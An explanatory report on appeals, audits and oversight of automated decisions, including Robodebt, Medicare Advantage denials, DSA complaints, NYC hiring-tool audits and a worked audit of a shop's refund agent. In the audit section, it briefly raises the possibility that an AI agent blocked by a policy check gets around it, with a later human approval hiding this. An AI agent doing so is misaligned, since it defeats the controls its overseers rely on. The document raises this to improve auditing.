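The insurers' association objected that the inspectors' report gave a misleading impression, because insurers had approved 95% of requests in 2018, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). That figure is compatible with the inspectors' 13%, which applies only to the 5% of requests that insurers denied. The result is about 0.65% of all requests, a small share that still affects a lot of patients.

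### Complaints against online platforms

The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to report how many complaints they receive and the outcomes. Maynard added up their reports for the second half of 2025 in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. The platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and reversed their original decision, wholly or in part, in 39.1% of them.

Maynard's figures for individual services are consistent with this total, but they come from the same self-reported data. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives a lower official rate over a longer period, 30% of 165 million appealed decisions since the Act first applied. The rate may be lower because practices changed or because the Commission counted more complaints in the denominator. Google Search, for example, reported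 17.8 million complaints without any outcomes, and including them would reduce Maynard's rate from 39.1% to 28%.

Reversal rates also differ widely between services, which an average does not show. YouTube reversed 9.6% of the decisions users complained about, and the online retailer SHEIN reversed 93.5%. A marketplace's rate may be high because it removed many products too hastily, or because sellers supplied a missing document when they complained.

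Users can also take disputes to independent bodies such as Appeals Centre Europe, which received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could see the content. The rate was 52% for content that platforms had removed and 63% for potentially harmful content that they had left up. In most disputes about suspended accounts, the platforms didn't supply the content, so the 59% is weak evidence about suspensions.

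| Source | Cases in the figure | Who reviews them | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFF, 2024 | Denied requests for treatment that someone appealed | The insurer | 80.7% |
| Maynard, second half of 2025 | Users' complaints with a reported outcome | The platform | 39.1% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026 | Disputes whose content the centre could see | An independent body | 59% |

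Insurers do not necessarily make twice as many errors as platforms. A doctor who appeals for a patient knows the medical records, while a user can complain about a deleted comment with a few clicks. "Wrong" also means something different in each case, because insurers apply coverage rules and platforms apply their own terms. The Appeals Centre's cases come from people persistent enough to go to an outside body. Maynard found only one such dispute for roughly every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided themselves.

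Even figures for outside bodies vary widely. In Maynard's tally, 85.5% of decided disputes went against the platform in the second half of 2025. The European Commission reports 52% for closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025.

### Who does not appeal

The share of people who appeal varies widely with the kind of decision and the organisation that made it. Among Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024, it ranged from 1.6% of denials at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS. KFF also gives figures for traditional Medicare, where the government reviews a few kinds of request. The last column of this table is the product of the other two.

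| Service, 2022 | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
| Hospital outpatient care | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% |
| Medical equipment | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |

People almost never appealed equipment denials, but they usually won when they did. Perhaps only those with very strong cases appealed, or perhaps many others would also have won but found the paperwork too much trouble for something like a wheelchair cushion. Equipment ranks first of the three services by overturn rate but last by the share of all denials reversed, and neither ranking shows a regulator where most of the wrong denials are.

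Insurers report only totals, so these data don't show which patients don't appeal. In Australia, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) notes that people may lack the money, capacity or knowledge to seek a review. Applications to the national tribunal about social security are free, but some others cost up to A$3,496, and cases took an average of 38 weeks. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that letters about benefit debts still give little information on how a debt arose. People who receive these letters can't easily tell whether they have grounds to appeal.

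Measures against abuse may also deter honest people. Platforms reported 1.65 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in the second half of 2025, 1.52 million of them at YouTube, according to Maynard. Many of the complaints were presumably spam, but a user who isn't sure whether her complaint is good enough may decide not to risk a suspension.

The lender's re-review has identified 32 people who were entitled to a loan but didn't appeal. The lender should ask them why. If 20 of them hadn't understood the refusal letter, rewriting the letter would help more than hiring another reviewer.

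### From one reversal to the similar cases

A reversal is most useful if the reviewer records its cause. Suppose 24 of the lender's 300 reversals involved a court judgment against somebody else. The lender can then work outwards from those cases:

1. It corrects the 24 files and offers the loans.
2. It searches its records for every refusal in which it matched a court judgment by name alone, and finds 400.
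3. It compares dates of birth with the court register. In 90 of the 400 cases, the judgment belongs to someone else.
4. It runs the model again without the false entry. Seventy of the 90 people now score above 0.90. These include the 24 who won their appeals, so 46 others should have got a loan and don't know it.
5. It writes to the 46 without waiting for them to complain, and corrects the files of the 20 whom it would still have refused.
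6. It changes the matching rule, and until the new rule has proved reliable, an officer has to approve every refusal that depends on a court judgment.

The lender can do this search only because it recorded how it matched each judgment. It should also search the loans it granted, since a false judgment may have led it to charge some borrowers a higher rate.

The circumstances of the 46 people may have changed, so automatically reversing a two-year-old refusal could give someone a loan they can no longer afford. The lender should offer each person a new assessment and compensation for any extra interest they paid elsewhere.

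When the cause is less obvious, comparing the reversals with all refusals can help find it. Name-only matches appear in 4% of the refusals (400 of 10,000) but in 8% of the reversals (24 of 300), which is reason enough to investigate. A single case can also justify an investigation if it exposes a faulty rule. The HHS Office of Inspector General found insurers that required an x-ray before they would approve more advanced imaging, although Medicare's rules didn't. A rule like that can affect every patient who needs a scan.

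The similar cases may not be in the shop's log. Staff reversed 45 of the agent's refusals last month. If 20 of those customers had sent photographs to an address the agent doesn't read, the shop should search that mailbox for other photographs and compare the senders with its list of refused refunds.

Deployers lose much of this information when they settle a case quietly. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined how four Australian agencies learned from tribunal cases. At two of them, which handle workers' compensation and disability support, about three-quarters of cases settled. None of the four put much effort into analysing settled cases. Settlements can also make an overturn rate look better, since a company that pays its strongest opponents before a ruling will lose a smaller share of the remaining cases. The Ombudsman therefore recommends that senior managers receive quarterly reports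 on settlement, withdrawal and reversal rates.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an organisation loses appeals but keeps using the same process. From 2015 to 2019, the government used an automated system, based on simple arithmetic rather than a trained model, to demand money back from people who had received benefits. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight.

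Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and received benefits for the second half. Averaging her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights gave A$500 a fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights when she had correctly reported no earnings. The department demanded repayment unless she could prove otherwise, which sometimes required payslips from five years earlier.

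In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that debts calculated this way were unlawful, and he ruled the same way four more times that year. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that a Royal Commission later counted 431 cases in which the tribunal wasn't satisfied that the averaged debts were accurate, and 114 in which it accepted averaging. The government had lost 79% of these cases, and the Royal Commission found that the 114 decisions in its favour hadn't considered the relevant law.

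Each ruling settled only the case before the tribunal. The department didn't appeal the rulings it lost and kept using averaging for everyone else. The tribunal's first tier held its hearings in private and didn't publish its decisions, so other people with similar debts couldn't find out that the government kept losing. An appeal to the second tier would have made the cases public.

Some of this was poor organisation. The Royal Commission found that the two departments involved had no system for reviewing tribunal decisions or telling senior staff about important ones. The official in charge of internal reviews admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). But some officials knew about the legal doubts and hid them. The Ombudsman investigated the scheme in early 2017 and concluded that it complied with the law.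 In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation.

The scheme continued for two and a half years after Carney's first ruling, until the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging broke social security law. According to the final figures reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. About 700 people got money back for every tribunal decision on averaging.

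The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the departments identify significant tribunal decisions and send them to senior officials, and that the tribunal publish them. It also recommended that nobody collect a debt while it is in dispute unless the law expressly allows it. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle. The new tribunal that replaced the old one in October 2024 must publish decisions with important legal conclusions and can inform ministers of systemic problems.

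That same month, however, the Department of Social Services announced that it would recalculate another group of debts using its own reading of the law instead of following a tribunal decision from August. A department may disagree with a tribunal about the law, but as a Federal Court judge said of Robodebt, it should then appeal so that a court can settle the question.

### Individual rights and systemic checks

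Robodebt provides evidence for both sides of a dispute over whether the law should rely mainly on an individual's right to challenge a decision or on checks of the whole system, such as audits and impact assessments. American proposals for regulating AI have mostly chosen system-wide checks, while the GDPR combines the two.

Supporters of an individual right to challenge decisions argue that anyone subject to a serious decision should have that right, including when a private company makes the decision. An audit can find an error rate of 10.6% without getting a loan for an applicant who was refused one. The applicant also knows things that an auditor doesn't, such as whether she has ever been to court. A company that expects challenges has a reason to keep good records and explain its decisions. Supporters recognise that the right achieves little unless people hear about the decision and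 can understand it.

The main objection to relying on appeals is the burden on the people affected. EPIC (2026), a US privacy organisation, made this argument in comments on draft British guidance about automated decisions. A person has to find the right procedure, gather evidence and wait for an answer, possibly without housing or food support. Some mistakes can't be undone, for instance when an employer has given the job to somebody else.

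The lender's reviewers spent 125 hours on 500 appeals and found 300 wrong refusals, or 2.4 per hour. The random re-review found 32 in 100 hours, or 0.32 per hour. Appeals therefore seem to take the lender much less time per error found, partly because the applicants do most of the work. If each of the 500 applicants spent three hours on their appeal, that adds 1,500 hours, and the rate falls to 0.18 per hour, lower than for the random re-review.

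Systemic checks have also failed. The Ombudsman had the power to investigate Robodebt as a whole but reached the wrong conclusion. In the United States, the inspectors recommended closer oversight of Medicare Advantage appeals in 2018, and the agency responsible still hadn't acted on the recommendation by March 2022. An investigator can be misled or ignored, whereas the people who took their debts to Carney at least got a ruling that their own debts were unlawful.

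The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended both a clear way for people to seek review and a body to monitor automated decisions. That seems right, but much also depends on who has to look for similar cases. The burden objection is very strong if each wrongly refused applicant must appeal separately, but weaker if a successful appeal obliges the lender to search its own records. Checking the 400 name-only matches at five minutes each would take about 33 hours, and 46 people would get a correction without asking for one.

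## What audit practice contributes

The lender's own staff choose which outcomes to measure, review the appeals and search the records for similar mistakes. They know the system well, but they also chose it, and some of them may lose a bonus if it works badly. An auditor has less at stake and works differently, and a deployer can use much of her method even if it can't afford an outside firm.

### What auditors do differently

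An auditor writes down her criteria before she sees any results. Suppose she decides in January that the lender's appeal reviews fail if reviewers miss more than two of 20 planted errors, and in June they miss three. The reviews fail. The head of appeals may argue that three is good for a new team, but he could have argued that in January, before anyone knew the result. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes a *criterion audit*, in which the auditor derives her criteria from the text of a law before testing anything.

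She also tests whether a *control*, a measure meant to prevent or catch mistakes, worked throughout a period. If she checks the shop's settings on 30 June and finds the approval rule switched on, she still won't know whether it was on in March. If she draws 59 payments at random from the half-year, she has about a 90% chance of including at least one payment from any particular week. For any particular day, the chance is only 28%, so she should also ask for the history of the settings.

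An auditor repeats some of the staff's decisions instead of asking them whether they were right. She can run the lender's stored model on the stored inputs, or give a second reviewer the same appeal. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, uses repetition to look for discrimination. His software scores each candidate twice, the second time with race, sex, age and closely related features set to the values of the advantaged group, and flags the decision if the result changes.

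On a public income dataset used in place of hiring data, reviewing the 5% of decisions that the software ranked highest found 55% of the harmed candidates, while choosing cases by group membership found 6%. But Barach counts a candidate as harmed if the second score would have reversed her rejection, so he partly tests the method against its own definition of harm. The software also misses discrimination through any feature that the auditor didn't think to change.

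Finally, an auditor reports to someone who can order changes. If the shop's auditor reported only to the refund team's manager, he could ignore her findings.

### An audit of the refund agent

Suppose that from January to June the shop's agent paid 6,000 refunds above €50, each of which needed an employee's approval. Before drawing a sample, the auditor defines a valid approval as one that a current employee with authority over that amount gave for that order before the money went out. She then draws 59 refunds at random from the payment company's statement rather than the shop's own log, because a sample from the log could not include payments missing from it.

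Fifty-eight of the 59 refunds pass. The other is a €140 refund approved from employee 14's account at 10:12, which the agent paid at 10:15. A query for missing or late approvals would not flag it. But according to the staff records, employee 14 had left the shop three weeks earlier, so somebody else may have used the account.

The failure rate in the sample is 1/59, or 1.7%. To find out how high the true rate p could be, the auditor looks for the value at which a sample of 59 would contain no failures or one failure only 5% of the time:

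(1 − p)⁵⁹ + 59p(1 − p)⁵⁸ = 0.05.

The solution is about 7.8%. If all 59 had passed, the limit would have been 5%, by the sampling formula for finding misconduct.

| Possible conclusion | Does the audit support it? |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 7.8% of the large refunds lacked a valid approval | Yes, with 95% confidence |
| Fewer than 5% did | No; this would have taken a planned sample of 93 with at most one failure |
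| About 100 of the 6,000 did | Only as a best estimate; the number could be as high as about 470 |
| The customer wasn't entitled to the €140 | No; the auditor tested the approval, not the customer's claim |
| The agent ignored the approval rule | No; it had an approval, from an account that the shop had failed to close |
| The agent's small refunds are reliable | No; the sample didn't include any |

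The auditor can now search for every refund approved from that account after the employee left. Suppose she finds 38. Warehouse records show returned goods for 31, while the other seven, worth €980 in total, went to the same two cards. She was lucky to discover this, because with 38 such refunds among 6,000, her sample had only a 31% chance of including one.

She should also look for blocked attempts before each approval. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email, and a person then approves a later version. The approval alone doesn't show whether the agent corrected a mistake or got around the policy.

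The auditor's report should recommend that the shop close accounts on the day employees leave. The owner should answer in writing, with a date, and the auditor should return a few months later to test the accounts of people who have left since.

### Separating operators, risk staff and auditors

Large companies often divide this work into three "lines". At the lender, the credit team runs the model, risk staff test it and can object to its use, and internal auditors check whether both groups do their jobs. The auditors report to the board and shouldn't design tests they will later assess. A well-known weakness of this arrangement is that each group may assume another has checked. The shop is too small for three groups, but a bookkeeper who approves no refunds could select the 59 payments.

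Raji and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, adapted internal audit to the development of AI systems, so that a company could find problems before release. Their process has five stages:

1. **Scoping:** the auditors establish what the system is for and whom it could harm.
2. **Mapping:** they find out who is building it and who makes which decisions.
3. **Collecting artifacts:** they gather the documents that development should have produced, such as descriptions of the model and its training data.
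4. **Testing:** they try to make the system fail, concentrating on the most serious risks.
5. **Reflection:** they compare the results with the company's principles and recommend whether to release the system, and with what changes.

If the lender's auditors had followed this process, they might have asked during mapping who decided that a name was enough to match a court judgment. An outside auditor who saw only the finished model would have found it hard to ask that question. But internal auditors work for the company whose product they may have to delay. Raji and colleagues accept that internal audits can't replace external ones.

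### What banks do with their models

In 2011, US bank regulators issued guidance on models, known as SR 11-7. It called for people outside the development team to validate each model, with enough knowledge and authority to challenge it. These validators had to assess the reasoning behind the model, monitor it in use and carry out *outcomes analysis*, which means comparing its predictions with what happened.

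Suppose the lender's model predicted that 240 of its 6,000 borrowers (4%) would default, but 300 did. If the defaults were independent of each other, chance alone would usually move the number by no more than about 30, so the model probably underestimated the risk. A recession could also explain the difference, since it affects many borrowers at once. The validators should therefore compare predictions with outcomes separately for different years and ranges of scores, although they can't do this for people the lender refused.

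Regulators replaced SR 11-7, their model risk guidance for banks, on 17 April 2026. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models among the documents they withdrew. The new guidance keeps validation, monitoring and outcomes analysis but is less demanding. It isn't enforceable, and banks won't face supervisory criticism for departing from it, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

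Mondaq's *Validating Models Under SR 26-2* explains that how closely a model is scrutinised now depends more on what the bank uses it for and how much is at stake. It also warns that validating models one at a time can miss the risk that several may fail together because they share an assumption or a supplier. The lighter approach is reasonable for a small bank with a few simple models. But risk staff who want to delay a profitable model may find it harder to persuade their managers without the threat of a regulator's criticism.

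The guidance doesn't cover generative or agentic AI. On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued a separate framework to help examiners assess how banks use these systems. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* notes that the framework creates no new requirements. OCC (2026) links risk to consequences rather than technical sophistication, so a simple agent that can start payments may need stronger controls than an advanced model that only drafts text. The framework includes testing, auditability and internal audit among the ways to get evidence that controls still work.

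Outcomes analysis needs adapting for agents. A lender can compare a credit model's probabilities with repayments, but the shop's agent only pays or declines, so the owner has to rely on checked samples of both decisions.

### Reporting without blame in aviation

Auditors and investigators learn more when people admit their mistakes. A clerk who has approved a fraudulent refund has good reason to keep quiet if the owner might fire him.

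American aviation has dealt with this problem since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report mistakes and near misses to the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the lessons. The aviation regulator, the FAA, generally can't use a report against the person who sent it. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it normally waives the penalty if the person reported it within ten days and has a clean recent record. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

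Accident investigations follow a similar principle. Under the international rules, their only objective is to prevent further accidents, and any proceedings about blame or liability should be separate.

The shop could promise not to discipline employees who promptly report an honest mistake, and have them report it to the bookkeeper instead of their manager. The promise would encourage people who work with the agent to report mistakes, but it wouldn't affect the agent, which has no career to protect, so the owner would still need its logs. As with appeals, the number of reports wouldn't show how often mistakes happen.

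The main objection is that people responsible for serious harm could escape the consequences. Aviation's exceptions largely address this. A senior official who misled an investigator, as happened with Robodebt, wouldn't be protected by reporting it afterwards. A bigger obstacle is that most organisations that deploy AI have no equivalent of NASA, a trusted body that can receive reports from competing companies and has no power to punish anyone.

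### New York City's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to commission annual bias audits of certain hiring and promotion tools, publish a summary on their websites and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex and racial group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, which is common in US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

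In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested how easily job seekers could find the audits. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched for information about 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both.

Employers that published no audit report may still have followed the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. Two companies can use the same software and have different duties because one gives the score more weight. An employer without a published report may have no such tool, may have ignored the law or may have kept an unfavourable audit private. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that don't, a problem Wright and colleagues call *null compliance*.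 Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

The public audit reports are probably a favourable selection. Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but people in the audit industry interviewed for Groves and colleagues' *Auditing Work* (2024) said that many, if not most, tools on the market fell below that level. Several audit firms also had clients who had paid for an audit and then chosen not to publish it. The interviews can't show how favourable the selection is.

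*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits from 44 reports published by November 2024 and found that missing data could hide a low impact ratio. Suppose 300 men and 300 women state their sex, and 150 of the men and 132 of the women advance. The impact ratio, which is the women's rate divided by the men's, is 44%/50% = 0.88. Another 100 men and 100 women leave the question blank, and 60 of these men and 20 of these women advance. With everyone included, the rates are 52.5% for men and 38% for women, and the ratio falls to 0.72.

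They also criticise the measures for not matching how employers use the tools. For software that scores candidates, the auditor reports how many people in each group score above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and 16 are men and four are women, the ratio for interviews is 0.25. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also report problems with the law's data and impact ratios. They work for an audit company that built software to carry out the required tests, so their criticism probably doesn't come from opposition to audits.

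Enforcement has been weak too. The State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the responsible department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. A low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

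### Annual audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act imposes a much wider audit duty. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor examines whether they meet all their main duties under the Act, including running a complaint system and assessing risks to society, and whether they keep any commitments made under codes of conduct.

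The auditor can't have sold the platform other services in the previous year that relate to the matters she audits, and her fee can't depend on the result. Her opinion must be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to explain in writing how it will respond to her recommendations, or why it won't follow them.

The first reports came out in late 2024, and several were negative. One failed duty is enough to make the overall opinion negative, so a platform with a minor gap in its advertising archive can receive the same opinion as one that ignores most complaints. Readers have to look at the findings on each duty to tell such cases apart.

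A more basic criticism is that the Act requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against serious risks without defining what that means for a particular platform. Auditors may therefore start from benchmarks that the platform has supplied, which weakens one of the main advantages of an audit, that the audited company doesn't set the criteria it is judged by. The auditor can still reject a weak benchmark, and the public can read her reasons.

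### Newer duties for AI developers

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits, starting in 2028, of large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. These audits won't cover the lender or the shop. Even if the shop's agent runs on an audited developer's model, the developer's audit can't show whether the shop closes the accounts of former employees.

California's AB 1405 would set up a public registry in which AI auditors enrol and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. The lender could then check more easily whom it was hiring, but enrolment alone wouldn't prove that an auditor was competent.

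In September 2026, six US technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, the Associated Press (2026) described it as a promise to "self-police". The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It could still lead to some audits before Illinois's audit duty begins in 2028, but a company that disliked its auditor's findings could leave without breaking any law.

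### Who pays the auditor

Most of these arrangements let the audited company choose and pay its auditor. An auditor who reports too many problems may lose the client.

There is good experimental evidence that the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects the accuracy of their reports, though it comes from pollution control. Industrial plants in Gujarat, India, normally hired the firms that measured their emissions. Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. In one group, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of their measurements. The other group kept the usual arrangement, and its auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the real figure was above it. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to falsely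 report a plant as compliant, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

The Gujarat arrangement seems better than client-paid audits for high-risk AI systems. Defenders of client-paid audits argue that financial auditors are also paid by their clients, and that reputation and legal liability keep most of them honest. This is less convincing for AI, where auditors have less of a reputation to lose and courts have had little chance to decide what they are liable for. A regulator could instead collect fees from lenders and assign the auditors itself, but it would need enough qualified auditors, and deciding whether a lender's refusal was fair is harder than measuring smoke from a chimney.

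### What the auditor gets to see

An independent auditor can still reach the wrong conclusion if the company chooses the evidence. In New York, most employers lease their tools from suppliers, and Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor can usually examine the supplier's software and training data. Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors can't audit a model thoroughly just by sending it questions and reading its answers. They want auditors to also have access to the model's inner workings and to information about its development.

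Companies reply that this would expose trade secrets, personal data and security weaknesses. The concern is legitimate, but an auditor can work on the company's premises and take no copies away. The METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack worked at OpenAI's offices, although OpenAI initially chose which transcripts they saw. Auditors should at least choose their own samples, and state in their reports what they asked for and didn't get.

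*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI developers. The lowest is a time-limited assessment, and the highest is continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The scale would make it harder for a company to present a two-week visit as a complete examination. The highest level would need technical methods that don't fully exist yet.

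### Paperwork, standards and results

An auditor can confirm that the lender has a written appeals procedure, trained reviewers and a signed form for every case, yet miss that the reviewers uphold almost every wrong refusal. There is reason to begin with documents, because they are quicker to check than results, some of which take two years to appear. But the auditor can also plant errors or repeat decisions without waiting for any loan to default.

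Without an agreed standard, shallow audits are easier to sell. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that New York's rules don't specify how auditors get access to a system, what evidence they collect or how they interpret it. Two competent auditors could therefore examine the same tool and disagree, and an employer could hire the one with the easier method.

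A detailed standard also has risks. New York specified a calculation, but employers can report a good impact ratio for scores above the median even if the ratio for interviews is poor. It may be better to standardise the method first. Every audit report could state its criteria, the period covered, where the list of cases came from, who drew the sample, how many cases failed and what the auditor couldn't see. Reports on hiring and lending could then use different measures of fairness and still be compared.

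Even a sound audit may change nothing. *AI Auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (Birhane et al., 2024) reviewed audits by academics, journalists, regulators, civil society groups and companies, and found that only some of them led to accountability. A company can ignore a fault that an outside researcher publishes if no regulator, court or customer takes it up. The shop's auditor is in a better position because the owner reads her report and can close employee 14's account the same day.
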